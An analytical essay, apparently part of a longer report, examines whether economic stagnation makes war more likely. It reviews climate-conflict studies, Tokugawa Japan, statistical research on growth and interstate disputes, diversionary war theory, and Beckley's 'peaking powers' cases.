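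Braumoeller thought that differences between groups of states explain more about conflict than human progress over time does. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that conflict varies within and between international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after 1815 or the Western liberal order after 1945. If so, growth may merely have coincided with peace in places where states had also agreed on rules.

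### Cold weather, poor harvests and war

Economic growth per person was close to zero throughout the preindustrial centuries, so it cannot explain why war broke out in one decade and not another. Weather did change from decade to decade, and wars could not cause those changes. In *Global Climate Change, War and Population Decline in Recent Human History* (2007), Zhang, Brecke and colleagues compared temperatures with wars around the world between 1400 and 1900. The HKU Bulletin's *The Link Between War and the Weather* (2008) puts the number of wars at more than 3,000.

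Wars were more frequent in cold periods. Zhang and colleagues describe how cooling reduced farm output and raised prices, and war, famine and population decline followed. According to *China's Land-Use Changes during the Past 300 Years*, China's population fell by 43% between 1620 and 1650 through war, starvation and epidemics. But Live Science's *Climate Change Can Spark War* reports that average temperatures reached extreme lows only three times in these five centuries, around 1450, 1640 and 1820. With so few cold periods, something else that happened at the same time could account for much of the pattern.

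Comparing places within the same decade avoids part of this problem. In *Winter is Coming*, Iyigun, Nunn and Qian (2017) mapped over 2,700 conflicts in Europe, North Africa and the Near East onto squares 400 kilometres wide, then checked whether conflict increased more over 50 years in squares that cooled more. They allowed for lasting differences between places and for anything that affected the whole region in a given decade, such as new weapons.

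If the previous half-century had brought no cooling, one standard deviation of extra cooling (a typical amount of variation) was associated with an increase in conflict of about 0.03 standard deviations. If temperatures had also fallen by one standard deviation during that half-century, the increase was about 0.09. The effects were strongest in good farming regions, in places that were already cold, and in areas that were politically fragmented at the start.

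A later version, *The Intensification Effects of Climate Change on Political Instability* (Iyigun, Mueller and Qian 2023), changed the method and found weaker results. It counted a 50-year temperature change as a cold shock if it was among the coldest quarter of the changes in that place. An isolated shock had no detectable effect. Two in a row raised the chance of conflict in a decade by 3.86 percentage points beyond their separate effects, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. With all the effects added up, the chance of conflict was about 2.9 points higher in a place with two shocks than in a place with none. The extra effect of consecutive shocks was clearer for conflicts within states than for wars between them, whereas the 2017 version found similar effects for both.

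These studies support the claim that economic decline causes conflict, but not that stagnation alone does. Long cold spells left farmers poorer than their parents, while the warmer places used for comparison also had hardly any growth but saw less fighting. Cold also led to war in ways that had little to do with dividing a fixed amount of resources. Hungry men were easier to recruit, and after the severe winter of 1708–9 a French general remarked that "the misfortune of the masses was the salvation of the kingdom". Armies could also march across frozen rivers.

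### Potatoes as a test of growth

The spread of the potato comes closer to testing growth against stagnation. Potatoes provide far more calories per acre than wheat or barley, and European farmers began to adopt them as a field crop in the late 1600s. Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, compared places that could grow potatoes well with places that could not, before and after 1700. For each standard deviation increase in potato growing, conflict fell by 0.26 standard deviations, and it stayed lower for two centuries.

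One explanation is that land became less worth fighting over. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a larger harvest can be worth less. If a 1% fall in price raises demand by only 0.5%, a 10% larger harvest lowers the price by about 17% and the value of the harvest by about 9%. Wages also rise, so a labourer gives up more by becoming a soldier. On balance conflict fell, although cheap food could also help armies, as in the "Potato War" of 1778–79, when soldiers could dig up their rations in the fields.

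This is the best evidence from before 1900 that growth reduces conflict compared with stagnation. In a strictly Malthusian economy, population growth would soon have used up the gain. Iyigun and colleagues suggest that the effect persisted because the link between income and population growth was weakening in most of Europe. The places that suited potatoes may also have differed in other ways that mattered after 1700. The researchers controlled for climate, terrain and other new crops, but it is harder to rule out industrialisation, which also reached parts of northern Europe early.

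### Peace without growth in Tokugawa Japan

Japan had more than two centuries of internal peace with very little economic growth. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600 and destroyed its last major rivals in 1615. Apart from a large rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan then had no civil war until the 1860s. Output per person rose by only a small fraction of 1% a year. The population grew considerably in the seventeenth century as farmers cleared new land, then stayed at roughly 30 million from the 1720s to the 1840s, and the country remained at peace.

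Regional lords had fought almost constantly in the century before Tokugawa rule, when the economy was just as poor. Political control had changed much more than growth. The shogun, who headed the Tokugawa government, and his retainers held about a quarter of the country's farmland, and he could confiscate or reassign other lords' lands. The lords had to bear the expense of spending about half their time in his capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. They could keep only one castle in each domain and needed permission to repair it or to arrange marriages with one another. The previous government had already taken most weapons from the villages.

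In Fearon's model, these rules gave any lord who rebelled more to lose from war and made it hard for any lord to gain strength suddenly. Slow growth may also have helped, since few domains could quickly outgrow the others. The order broke down after American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Two strong domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought modern weapons and led the overthrow of the shogun in 1868.

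Tokugawa Japan also had terrible famines, especially in the 1780s and 1830s, which set off many riots and peasant protests but no civil war. This agrees with the finding that cooling led to conflict mainly in politically fragmented regions. Similarly, Gat (2013) argues in *Is war declining* that the first great fall in violent deaths came when states emerged, thousands of years before modern growth.

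Tokugawa Japan is a counterexample to the claim that stagnation must lead to violence. But Thiel allowed that a society without growth might stay quiet in some deformed way, and Japan under the shoguns fixed people's status at birth, banned Christianity and forbade its subjects to travel abroad. Japan is also weak evidence about how stagnation affects rival great powers, because a single government held the country together and the sea protected it. Within 40 years of the shogun's fall, a faster-growing Japan had fought both China and Russia.

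### Growth and the size of armies

Farmers who can barely feed themselves cannot support many soldiers. In *The rise and fall of armies*, Adams (2024) collected estimates for ten European countries over a thousand years and found that the share of the population in the armed forces rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early twentieth century and then fell. As countries grew richer, fewer people had to work on the land and more could serve or make weapons. Later, governments increasingly replaced soldiers with equipment.

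Adams found a similar pattern across many countries between 1816 and 2007. His estimates imply that the share of the population in the military peaks when income reaches roughly $5,400 per person in 1990 prices, a little above Britain's level in 1913. Beyond that point armies shrink relative to the population, but they can still become more powerful because each soldier has far more equipment. Adams assumes that wars happen and does not explain why they start. His results suggest that early growth made larger wars possible, even if it also gave countries more to lose.

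### A rich economy that stops growing

Much of war's appeal before 1800 came from poverty and dependence on farmland, and neither returns when a rich economy stops growing. Its people still earn many times what they need to survive. Population growth is unlikely to push them back toward subsistence, since birth rates in most rich countries are too low to replace the population.

Conquest also remains a poor way to get rich. Gartzke argues that developed countries depend more on skills and capital than on land, and that occupying a hostile population takes a lot of expensive labour. Those conditions depend on the level of development, so they would persist through a century of zero growth. Some leaders still attempt conquest, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed, and oil or minerals can still be worth seizing.

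Gat's reasons for peace would mostly hold as well. Countries could still buy what they needed from abroad, provided governments kept markets open. If governments closed them, as many did in the 1930s, control of territory would become more valuable again.

Rich countries would also keep their governments' capacity to handle bad years. *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found that in Africa between 1989 and 2019, hot weather raised the risk of conflict much less in countries with higher income per person. Burke and colleagues think stronger states are a key reason. Existing weapons would also remain. Nuclear arsenals help deter war between great powers by making it far more destructive than any war before 1800, but that also makes a failure of deterrence much worse.

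The older record may make stagnation look too safe, because people then were not counting on growth. A farmer in 1700 did not expect his children to be twice as rich as he was, and no government had promised pensions that only a larger economy could pay for. Tokugawa Japan kept the peace among people who had never known rapid growth, so its history provides little evidence about how people behave when they lose growth they expected.

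## Statistical studies of growth and conflict between states

Political scientists test whether slow growth leads to war between states using large tables in which each row covers one country, or one pair of countries, in one year. Each row records whether a conflict began, how fast the economy had been growing, and other conditions that affect the risk, such as shared borders, alliances and forms of government. A statistical model then estimates how much more or less often conflicts began after slow growth when the other conditions were similar. Researchers often use growth from earlier years because a war can lower output in the year it starts.

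A world of 190 countries has 17,955 pairs, so a table of pairs by year soon has hundreds of thousands of rows. It contains much less information than its size suggests, because most pairs, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have neither the means nor a reason to fight. In *Economics and Conflict*, a review of the field, Schneider (2023) also objects that this method treats each pair as independent of the others, although a country that loses one trading partner can often find another.

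Comparing countries is also a poor way to study a slowdown that happens everywhere. If growth falls by two percentage points in every country at once, the differences between them stay the same. Only a comparison of different periods can show the effect, and many other things change between periods.

### Too few great-power wars

Great powers have fought each other in about ten wars since 1815, depending on which states count as great powers. If growth was slow in half of those years, and slow growth doubled the yearly risk of war, about seven of the ten wars would have begun in slow years. But if growth had no effect, there would still be a 17% chance of seven or more beginning in slow years. To pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, at least nine would have to begin in slow years. Even if slow growth did double the risk, that would happen only about one time in ten.

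Researchers mostly study militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These are common enough to analyse, but many are minor, such as a patrol boat seizing foreign trawlers. Some studies count only disputes in which people died. Even then, a condition that makes border clashes more common does not necessarily make a great-power war more likely.

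### Wars that follow growth

Some of the best-known studies link war to growth rather than stagnation. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars were more likely to begin when economies were recovering or booming. He drew on a study by the economist Alec Macfie, who had compared the outbreak of wars before 1914 with the trade cycle. Blainey thought that governments go to war when they are optimistic about winning, and that prosperity gives them money and confidence.

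This fits Fearon's bargaining model. In the example of two sides dividing $100, they cannot reach a deal if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%. A boom that raised each side's estimate from 65% to 75% would therefore cause a war.

A list of wars that began in years of economic growth proves little by itself, because economies grow in most years. If economies expand in seven years out of ten and growth has no influence on war, about seven wars in ten will begin during an expansion.

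In *Long Cycles* (1988), Joshua Goldstein compared great-power wars since 1495 with "long waves", alternating phases of expansion and stagnation that together last about 50 years. He found that the phases differed mainly in how deadly their wars were, with the deadliest wars concentrated in the expansions. According to Schneider, Goldstein concluded that expansions make major wars affordable and that these wars then disrupt long-term growth.

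The dating of the waves is a weakness. Output figures are scarce before the nineteenth century, so Goldstein relied heavily on prices, which large wars tend to push up. A war could therefore help create the upswing that seems to explain it. Goldstein tried to address this by testing which series moved first. Schneider also notes that Beck (1991) found no fixed interval at which the deadliest wars recur.

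In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, Charles Boehmer (2010) tested the effect of growth more directly, using data on states around the world from 1875 to 1999. He found that growth raised the risk of violent conflict between states, while slowdowns did not. He argues that several years of growth make leaders more determined, and so more likely to meet force with force and to escalate. In *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, Boehmer and Sacko (2023) found that growth also made war itself more likely, whether they analysed single states or pairs, and that trade and democracy made it less likely.

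Rearmament probably does not explain the overall result. Preparing for war can produce growth, as it did in Germany in the 1930s, but Boehmer examined military spending separately and found that its growth did not raise the risk. The effects of optimism and power are harder to separate, because a state that grows quickly usually becomes stronger relative to its rivals, and either its confidence or their fear of it could lead to war. If the cause is the power shift, growth that all states share equally would not have the same effect.

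### A small effect of slow growth

John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir reported some evidence for the opposite view in a 2006 study of pairs of states between 1921 and 2001. Poor growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start a fatal dispute. The effect was small compared with that of democracy itself. Two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs, and growth is rarely poor enough to offset this. Schneider takes the study as evidence that downturns do not give elected leaders enough reason to start disputes.

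The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Oneal and Tir asked who starts a dispute, while Boehmer's theory is mostly about how states behave once they are in one. A slump might lead a few governments to start disputes, and a boom might make governments less willing to back down from them. Neither study suggests that slow growth greatly increases the risk of war.

### How diversionary war is supposed to work

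Oneal and Tir were testing the theory of diversionary war, in which leaders start or escalate a conflict to distract citizens from trouble at home. This is a common explanation of how a slump could lead to war. For it to work, several things have to happen:

1. Growth falls, and the leader becomes more likely to lose office.
2. The leader expects a foreign conflict to improve the chance of staying in power.
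3. The leader finds a suitable opponent that does not back away.
4. The leader prefers a conflict to other remedies, such as spending more money or arresting opponents.

A leader might expect to benefit from a war because citizens will blame the enemy for the government's failures or rally around their own side against a foreign threat. A desperate leader may also gamble on war without expecting either. Suppose a president has a 10% chance of staying in office if the country remains at peace. If a war would bring a 30% chance of victory, which would keep the president in office, and a 70% chance of defeat and removal, starting it would triple the president's chance of staying. A president with a 90% chance in peacetime would have good reason to avoid the same war, because it would reduce that chance to 30%.

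### Do insecure leaders start conflicts?

In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans tested this reasoning on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Fear of losing office may affect whether a leader starts an international crisis, and the prospect of a crisis may affect whether the leader loses office, so they estimated both effects together.

Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. On average, a leader had about a 1% chance of starting one in any year. A higher risk of crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office, which is the opposite of a rally effect. Leaders who ended a crisis with a victory or a draw were 44–50% less likely to lose office than leaders who stayed at peace. This supports the part of the gambling argument about the rewards of success, but not the prediction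 that insecure leaders start more crises.

Chiozza and Goemans found that growth had two opposing effects on whether leaders started crises. Leaders whose economies grew faster, as measured by energy use per person, were less likely to lose office, and this security made them more likely to start a crisis. Apart from that, faster growth made a crisis less likely, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Slow growth did threaten leaders' hold on office, as the theory requires, but in these data the threat did not make them more aggressive.

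Because the researchers analysed leaders one at a time, they could not fully account for the opponent. For example, they had no measure of the military balance between two states or of whether those states shared a border.

Opponents may also change their behaviour when they see a leader in trouble. *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* examined this using records of how rivals acted toward the United States, and found qualified support. If likely targets avoid confrontation, a leader who wants a diversionary conflict may not find one, and statistics on actual conflicts would then understate how tempted leaders are to seek one.

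The most favourable evidence for the theory comes from a study of American presidents between 1953 and 1988 by Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides (1995). They found that the United States had a more than 60% chance of starting or escalating a conflict in years when the economy was doing badly and the president could still seek re-election, compared with about 30% in other years. Few of those 36 years met both conditions, so the higher figure rests on a small sample.

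Later findings are mixed. Schneider cites work by Brulé, who found a stronger diversionary tendency when Congress opposed the president, and by Carter, who found that presidents often use more hostile language during downturns. But Davies (2002) found no major effect of economic conditions on the use of force. The United States can bomb a weak opponent at little risk, so even a firm result for presidents would be weak evidence about war between equally powerful states.

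### The Falklands, Cyprus and China

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 is the standard example of diversionary war. Argentina's economy was shrinking, inflation was above 100%, and trade unions had led a large protest against the military junta three days earlier. *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) examined this case and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because diversionary war theory ought to explain both easily, but it found little support for the theory in either.

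Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2022) also doubt the usual account that Argentina's junta invaded the Falklands to distract the public. Using declassified interviews with senior officials who took part in the decision, they trace the invasion to long-term changes in power and to psychological biases among the junta's members. They build on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people will gamble to avoid a loss. On this reading, Argentina's decline contributed to the war because its leaders wanted to avoid further losses abroad.

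China's slowdown has revived the question of whether slower growth makes war more likely. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* presents aggression abroad as a way for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to win public support and deter dissatisfied elites from moving against him. Chinese survey respondents have overwhelmingly backed even an invasion of the disputed Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. But support for a hypothetical war among people who already hold nationalist views does not show that a slump increases such support.

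Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, used a survey experiment to test whether domestic conditions change people's foreign policy preferences. They showed Chinese citizens material about an economic slowdown or the coronavirus. The material had strong effects of its own, but the researchers found no sign that domestic conditions changed these preferences in hundreds of different analyses of the data.

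In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, Fravel (2023) concludes that China's leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion, partly because the state has more direct ways to control protest and public opinion. But he argues that leaders who feel vulnerable because of a weak economy may react more strongly to foreign challenges, to deter others from taking advantage. This mechanism resembles a commitment problem more than a diversion, and it would make a slowdown most dangerous when other countries provoke the slowing state.

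### Rich countries and growing countries

Gartzke, who popularised the term "capitalist peace" in a 2007 article, argued that economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign-policy interests make states less likely to fight. Development here mainly means how rich a country is rather than how fast its economy is growing, and a decade of zero growth changes a country's wealth little.

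Capital markets can also help prevent war, whether or not economies are growing. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace*, note that economic ties between countries go far beyond trade. When the government of a financially open country threatens a rival, investors may withdraw their money. By accepting that loss and going ahead anyway, the government shows that it is serious, so the rival can judge its resolve without a war. This reduces misjudgment, the first of Fearon's two problems. Investors can withdraw money from a rich country with a stagnant economy as easily as from one that is growing.

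*A Modern Peace?* (2016) draws on Schumpeter to argue, much as Gat does, that industrialised states gain more from investing at home than from conquest. This explanation depends on growth more than the others do, because investment at home becomes less attractive when its returns fall, though they would have to fall a long way before conquest became more profitable.

Conflict may also not rise or fall steadily with income. *Violent Adolescence* (2005) found that states at middle levels of development were more prone to disputes than either very poor or very rich ones. Very poor states cannot project much force and very rich ones have less to gain from territory, while states in between have both the means and a motive to fight. If so, stagnation would keep a rich country at a relatively peaceful level of income but hold a middle-income country longer at the most dangerous level.

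Latin America does not fit well with the idea that slower growth makes war between states more likely. Income per person in the region fell during the 1980s and has grown slowly since the mid-2010s, yet the only sizeable war between two Latin American states in that period was the brief border conflict between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. Other features of the region, such as its old and mostly settled borders, may have kept the peace, but its history shows that middle-income countries can go decades with little growth and few wars against each other.

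Critics of the capitalist peace have mainly defended the rival explanation, democracy. Schneider reports that democracies still tend to avoid fighting each other when the statistics account for economic factors, and that Imai and Lo (2021) found this tendency statistically more robust than the link between smoking and lung cancer. In *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003) studied fatal disputes from 1885 to 1992 and concluded that the two explanations overlap. Trade reduced conflict regardless of a country's income, whereas democracy did so only in sufficiently developed states.

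Schneider also summarises work by Gartzke and Weisiger (2014) in which war between two states was less likely when the world as a whole was more developed, but not when the two states themselves were. World development has risen over time along with many other things, including international organisations and nuclear weapons, so the cause is hard to identify. If development is the cause, an end to growth would stop the world from becoming safer in this way but would not undo the improvement so far.

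### The 2008 financial crisis

The 2008 crisis provides a rough test of whether a slowdown that hits most countries at once leads to conflict between them. World output shrank in 2009 for the first time since the Second World War, and the volume of world trade fell by about a tenth. Many commentators expected a return to the protectionism and conflict of the 1930s.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that international cooperation had largely held after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments coordinated stimulus spending through the G20 group of large economies, central banks lent one another currency, and most countries kept their markets open. Four years after the crisis began, world trade was above its earlier peak, whereas at the same stage of the Great Depression it was still about a quarter below its peak. Drezner also cited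 figures showing that violence between states had declined since the crisis began and that most countries in the sample had cut military spending.

The best-known war between states in 2008, between Russia and Georgia, began in August, five weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so it is not evidence that the downturn after the collapse led to war. Russia's economy had grown rapidly for several years before the war, which, if anything, fits Boehmer's findings better than the argument that stagnation makes war more likely.

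Copeland's theory offers one explanation for the calm, since governments that expect to keep their access to markets have less reason to fight. But that explanation also makes the crisis a weaker test of what a permanent slowdown would do, because China's economy grew by about 9% even in 2009, world output recovered the next year, and few leaders thought growth had ended for good. The crisis shows that a severe global recession need not lead to war, at least if markets stay open and people expect a recovery.

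### Conflict since 2010

If the crisis had a delayed effect, it might show up in later conflict counts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict involving a state when fighting between a government and another organised party kills at least 25 people in a year, and classes it as a war when at least 1,000 die. For 2024, UCDP counted 61 such conflicts, the most since its records begin in 1946, and 11 of them were wars. Most of the 61 conflicts were within countries, and only a handful were between states.

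The rise in the number of conflicts does not closely match the timing of the slowdown in world growth. UCDP's count rose from about 30 in 2010 to more than 50 in 2015, although world growth was fairly steady after the rebound of 2010. The spread of the Islamic State armed group explains much of that rise. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, its fastest growth in decades, but the number of conflicts hardly changed.

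Wars between states in the 2020s have not followed a single economic pattern. Azerbaijan went to war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, as its economy shrank. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after a year of recovery that followed a long period of slow growth. India was growing by more than 6% a year when it exchanged air and missile strikes with Pakistan in May 2025. World growth has been slower and conflict more common in the 2020s, so slow growth and conflict do coincide when whole decades are compared. But that is a single comparison, and a few large wars with their own political causes account for most of the deaths.

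### War as a cause of slow growth

Some of that association probably exists because conflict slows growth. De Groot, Bozzoli and colleagues estimated in *The global economic burden of violent conflict* that world GDP would have been 12% higher in 2014 if there had been no violent conflict since 1970. Spread over 44 years, that is a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. Civil wars accounted for most of the loss.

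Wars between states also leave lasting damage. *War! What is it Good For?* compared countries between 1960 and 2000, weighting each conflict by the number of deaths. A 10% increase in conflict was associated with an average reduction of 1.2–1.6% in a country's income per person in 2000. One reason is lost trade. Schneider cites Glick and Taylor (2010), who found that war's damage to trade is large, long-lasting and extends to countries that are not fighting. Barbieri and Levy (1999), however, had found that war often did not reduce trade between enemies by much.

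Using growth from the year before a war reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of the war for a cause, but does not remove it. Investors may leave a country when they expect a war, which lowers growth before the fighting starts. Sanctions can have the same effect. Both would make slow growth look more dangerous than it is. Rearmament can bias the results the other way by raising output before the war.

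The expectation of peace might also slow growth. History News Network's *The Lack of Major Wars May Be Hurting Economic Growth* excerpts the opening of a 2014 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that governments pursue growth less urgently when they do not fear a major war. He thought the possibility of war makes governments get basic decisions right, such as funding science or freeing up markets, but he did not claim that fighting itself helps an economy. His examples included nuclear power, the computer and modern aircraft, which the United States developed faster because it wanted to defeat the Axis powers or win the Cold War.

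These examples make the idea plausible for particular technologies, but they do not show that threats raise growth overall. Japan's economy grew by about 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s while its government spent around 1% of GDP on defence, although Japan was an American ally and benefited from technology that the Cold War rivalry produced. Fear of war has returned in the 2020s, but world growth has not sped up so far.

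If Cowen is right, long periods of peace and slow growth could occur together even though stagnation does nothing to keep the peace. His argument also suggests that part of the link Boehmer found between growth and later war could come from threats, since a government that feels threatened may both promote growth and prepare to fight.

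## Great powers whose growth slowed

Great powers have rarely fought each other, so the histories of individual countries may be more useful than statistics for understanding how leaders react when growth slows. In the best-known study of such cases, Michael Beckley of Tufts University concludes that the most dangerous kind of country is a "peaking power", his term for a fast-rising state whose growth has slowed but not stopped.

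### From slowdown to expansion

A rising state usually profits from the world as it is, so it has good reason to be patient. Beckley (2023), in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, asks why some rising states take large risks anyway. His answer is that a long boom gives a country the means to expand, and a slowdown then gives it the motive. The argument has several steps:

1. Years of rapid growth pay for a strong military, raise the hopes of leaders and citizens, and alarm other states.
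2. Growth slows for long enough that leaders doubt it will recover.
3. They begin to fear unrest at home and rivals who might exploit their weakness.
4. Reforms that could restore growth would take years and hurt the interests that keep the government in power.
5. Leaders suppress dissent instead, and look abroad for markets, raw materials and prestige while they are still strong enough to get them.

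The political scientist Charles Doran earlier linked aggression to "critical points" in a state's relative power. Beckley adds an economic cause. He also thinks declining powers are less dangerous, because they often have to cut back to stay solvent.

Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* examines great powers over the past 150 years that grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the following decade. It finds nearly a dozen, none of which "quietly accepted a new normal of slower growth". These criteria count a country that slows from 10% to 5% as a peaking power but exclude one that slows from 3% to zero, so most of the evidence concerns slowdowns rather than stagnation.

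Beckley thinks two conditions largely decide how violent the expansion becomes. One is how open the world economy is, because a country that can still trade abroad has less need to seize anything. The other is the type of regime. Where the state owns or protects large firms, their managers influence the government, which tries to find them new markets by force or pressure when profits fall at home. He lists five state-dominated economies that faced closing markets: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and today's Russia. All five turned to military coercion or conquest.

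The growth rates below are approximate. Most come from Angus Maddison's historical estimates of output. The rates for industry in imperial Russia are Alexander Gerschenkron's estimates, and those for Russia since 1999 are official figures.

| Power | Fast growth | Slower growth | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% (1870s) | 3% (1880s); almost none in 1892–96 | War with Spain in 1898 |
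| Russia | 8% (industry, 1890s) | 1.5% (industry, 1900–06) | War with Japan in 1904 |
| Japan | 5% (1910s) | 2.5% (1920s) | Arms cuts, then conquest from 1931 |
| Germany | 4% (1925–29) | Output fell by a sixth (1929–32) | World war in 1939 |
| France | 5% (1960–73) | 2% (1973–83) | Small interventions in Africa |
| Japan | 9% (mid-1950s to 1973) | 4% (1974–90) | Foreign investment, no war |
| Soviet Union | 5% (1960s) | 2% (1970s and 1980s) | Invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, withdrawal in 1989 |
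| Russia | 7% (1999–2008) | 1% (2009–13) | Annexation of Crimea in 2014 |

### The United States and Russia around 1900

After a series of depressions, the United States raised its tariffs, built a large navy and took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain. Beckley (2024) adds in *The End of China's Rise & the Future of Global Order* that many Americans blamed their economic troubles on the closing of the frontier, which had left no open land to settle.

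The timing fits his argument less well. President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, governed during the worst of the 1890s depression. He threatened Britain over Venezuela, but he withdrew a treaty to annex Hawaii and resisted calls for war over Cuba. His Republican successor, William McKinley, annexed Hawaii and fought Spain in 1898, about ten months into the recovery. Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, notes that Republicans favoured this kind of expansion and Democrats opposed it. The slump may have helped the Republicans win office, but the party in power explains the timing better than the growth rate does.

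Russia's industrial boom of the 1890s ended around 1900. Beckley argues that the government then gave up "peaceful penetration" of East Asia through trade and investment, and sent 170,000 troops to occupy parts of Manchuria and Korea. But Russia had begun the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891 and taken over Port Arthur, on the Chinese coast, in 1898, both during the boom. The slump may have made this existing policy of expansion more aggressive.

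Japan started the war in February 1904, partly because Russia would be harder to beat once the railway was finished. This is closer to a preventive war against a power gaining strength in the region than to an attack by a peaking power. Some of Beckley's figures also include effects of the war. He reports that 70% of the empire was under martial law by 1905 and that the navy's budget rose by 40% between 1901 and 1905, but by 1905 Russia was losing the war and facing a revolution.

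### Germany and Japan before the world wars

In *China Is a Declining Power*, Brands and Beckley (2021) use Germany in 1914 as an example of a state that went to war because its relative power was about to fade. Yet the German economy had not slowed. It grew by about 3% a year between 1900 and 1913, which is too slow to count as a boom under Beckley's rule, and growth did not fall sharply afterwards.

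Russia's growth worried German leaders. Zelikow (2019) recounts in *Decline or Renewal?* that Russia recovered so quickly from its defeat in 1905 that by 1912 its national income was 97% of Britain's. It also began an arms programme due to finish in 1917. On 7 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, talked with his aide Kurt Riezler, whose diary mentions Russia's rapidly growing military power and Austria's weakness. Zelikow does not think Bethmann was planning a preventive war at that point, but he thinks these fears shaped the crisis. The First World War followed years of growth in both Germany and Russia, and a rival's rise explains Germany's part in it better than slow growth at home.

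Other explanations have little to do with power shifts. *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War* attributes much of Germany's conduct to the domestic groups that gained or lost from an open economy. Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) argues that Brands and Beckley chose the theory of the war that suited them and presented it as settled history.

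The Depression helped bring Adolf Hitler to power, but he had already written of conquering land in the east in the mid-1920s, while the economy was growing. By 1938, after several years of rearmament, German output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1932. Ideology therefore explains most of what he wanted, though shortages of raw materials and foreign currency gave him further reason to hurry. The United States had an even deeper depression but did not try to conquer its neighbours.

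Japan's growth fell by half in the 1920s, after a boom during the First World War. Yet Japan accepted limits on its navy in 1922 and cut four divisions from its army in 1925, which suggests that slower growth is not enough to cause aggression. Its army seized Manchuria in September 1931, when export markets had collapsed and other countries were raising tariffs. The full-scale invasion of China came in 1937, after six years in which the economy had grown by about 5% a year, and the attack on the United States in 1941 followed an American oil embargo. Fear of closed markets and the army's growing control over the government both began before the recovery, and they fit this sequence much better than the growth rate does.

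### Slowdowns since the 1970s

Japan's growth fell by more than half after the oil shock of 1973. According to Beckley, it quintupled its foreign investment by the early 1980s, bought stakes in mines and high-technology firms abroad, acquired hundreds of modern aircraft and ships, and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. Japan did not go to war, which Beckley attributes to open markets that let its firms expand abroad peacefully.

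A deeper slowdown came after share and land prices crashed in the early 1990s. Growth fell from about 4% a year in the 1980s to little more than 1% in the 1990s, which also meets his rule, and stayed near 1% in the 2000s. No other modern great power has come so close to stagnation for so long. Japan kept military spending at about 1% of GDP, and its forces still fought no one. This is good evidence that a rich country can stay at peace despite very slow growth, but Japan's constitution restricts the use of force, its population was ageing, and the United States protected it throughout. A country that depends on a foreign army also may not count as a great power.

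After its postwar boom faded, France sent 14,000 troops to its former African colonies or kept them there, and Beckley counts a dozen interventions over two decades. But France had already sent troops into Gabon in 1964 and Chad in the late 1960s, when the French economy was growing by about 5% a year.

Two Soviet leaders responded very differently to the same slowdown. Growth had halved by the time Leonid Brezhnev's government invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It mainly feared losing a communist government on its border, and high oil prices were bringing in plenty of foreign currency. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, with growth no better, the Soviet Union signed arms treaties, cut its army by half a million men, left Afghanistan and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. Ideology and the choice of leader seem to have mattered more here than growth or access to markets.

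Beckley's account of Russia before 2014 is more persuasive. The 2008 crisis ended a boom built on oil, gas and minerals. Vladimir Putin then pressed former Soviet states to join a trade bloc led by Russia, but Ukraine resisted. The dispute helped bring down Ukraine's government and led Russia to annex Crimea. In Tufts Now (2026), Beckley says Putin wanted to raise trade barriers around these states while they lowered theirs toward Russia.

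Even so, oil sold for more than $100 a barrel for most of the three years before the annexation. Russia had also tried to influence Ukraine's 2004 election and invaded Georgia while its economy was still booming. The slowdown gave Putin a new reason to hold on to Ukraine, but he would probably have feared losing it to the European Union, and facing a similar revolution at home, even if growth had continued.

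### How much these cases prove

Beckley writes that a peaking power is certain to expand abroad in some way, and that the question is whether it does so by force. But if Japan's purchases of foreign mines and Germany's invasion of Poland both count as expansion, almost every great power would qualify. Counting only wars with another great power gives a less alarming result. Three of the eight cases in the table led to such a war: Russia in 1904 (when Japan attacked first), Germany in 1939 and Japan in 1941.

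Powers have also gone to war without a slowdown in growth. Prussia fought Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, while its industry was growing quickly, and Japan fought China in 1894 while it was industrializing. The expansion of slowing powers therefore does not show that the slowdown was the reason, unless they fight more often than fast-growing powers.

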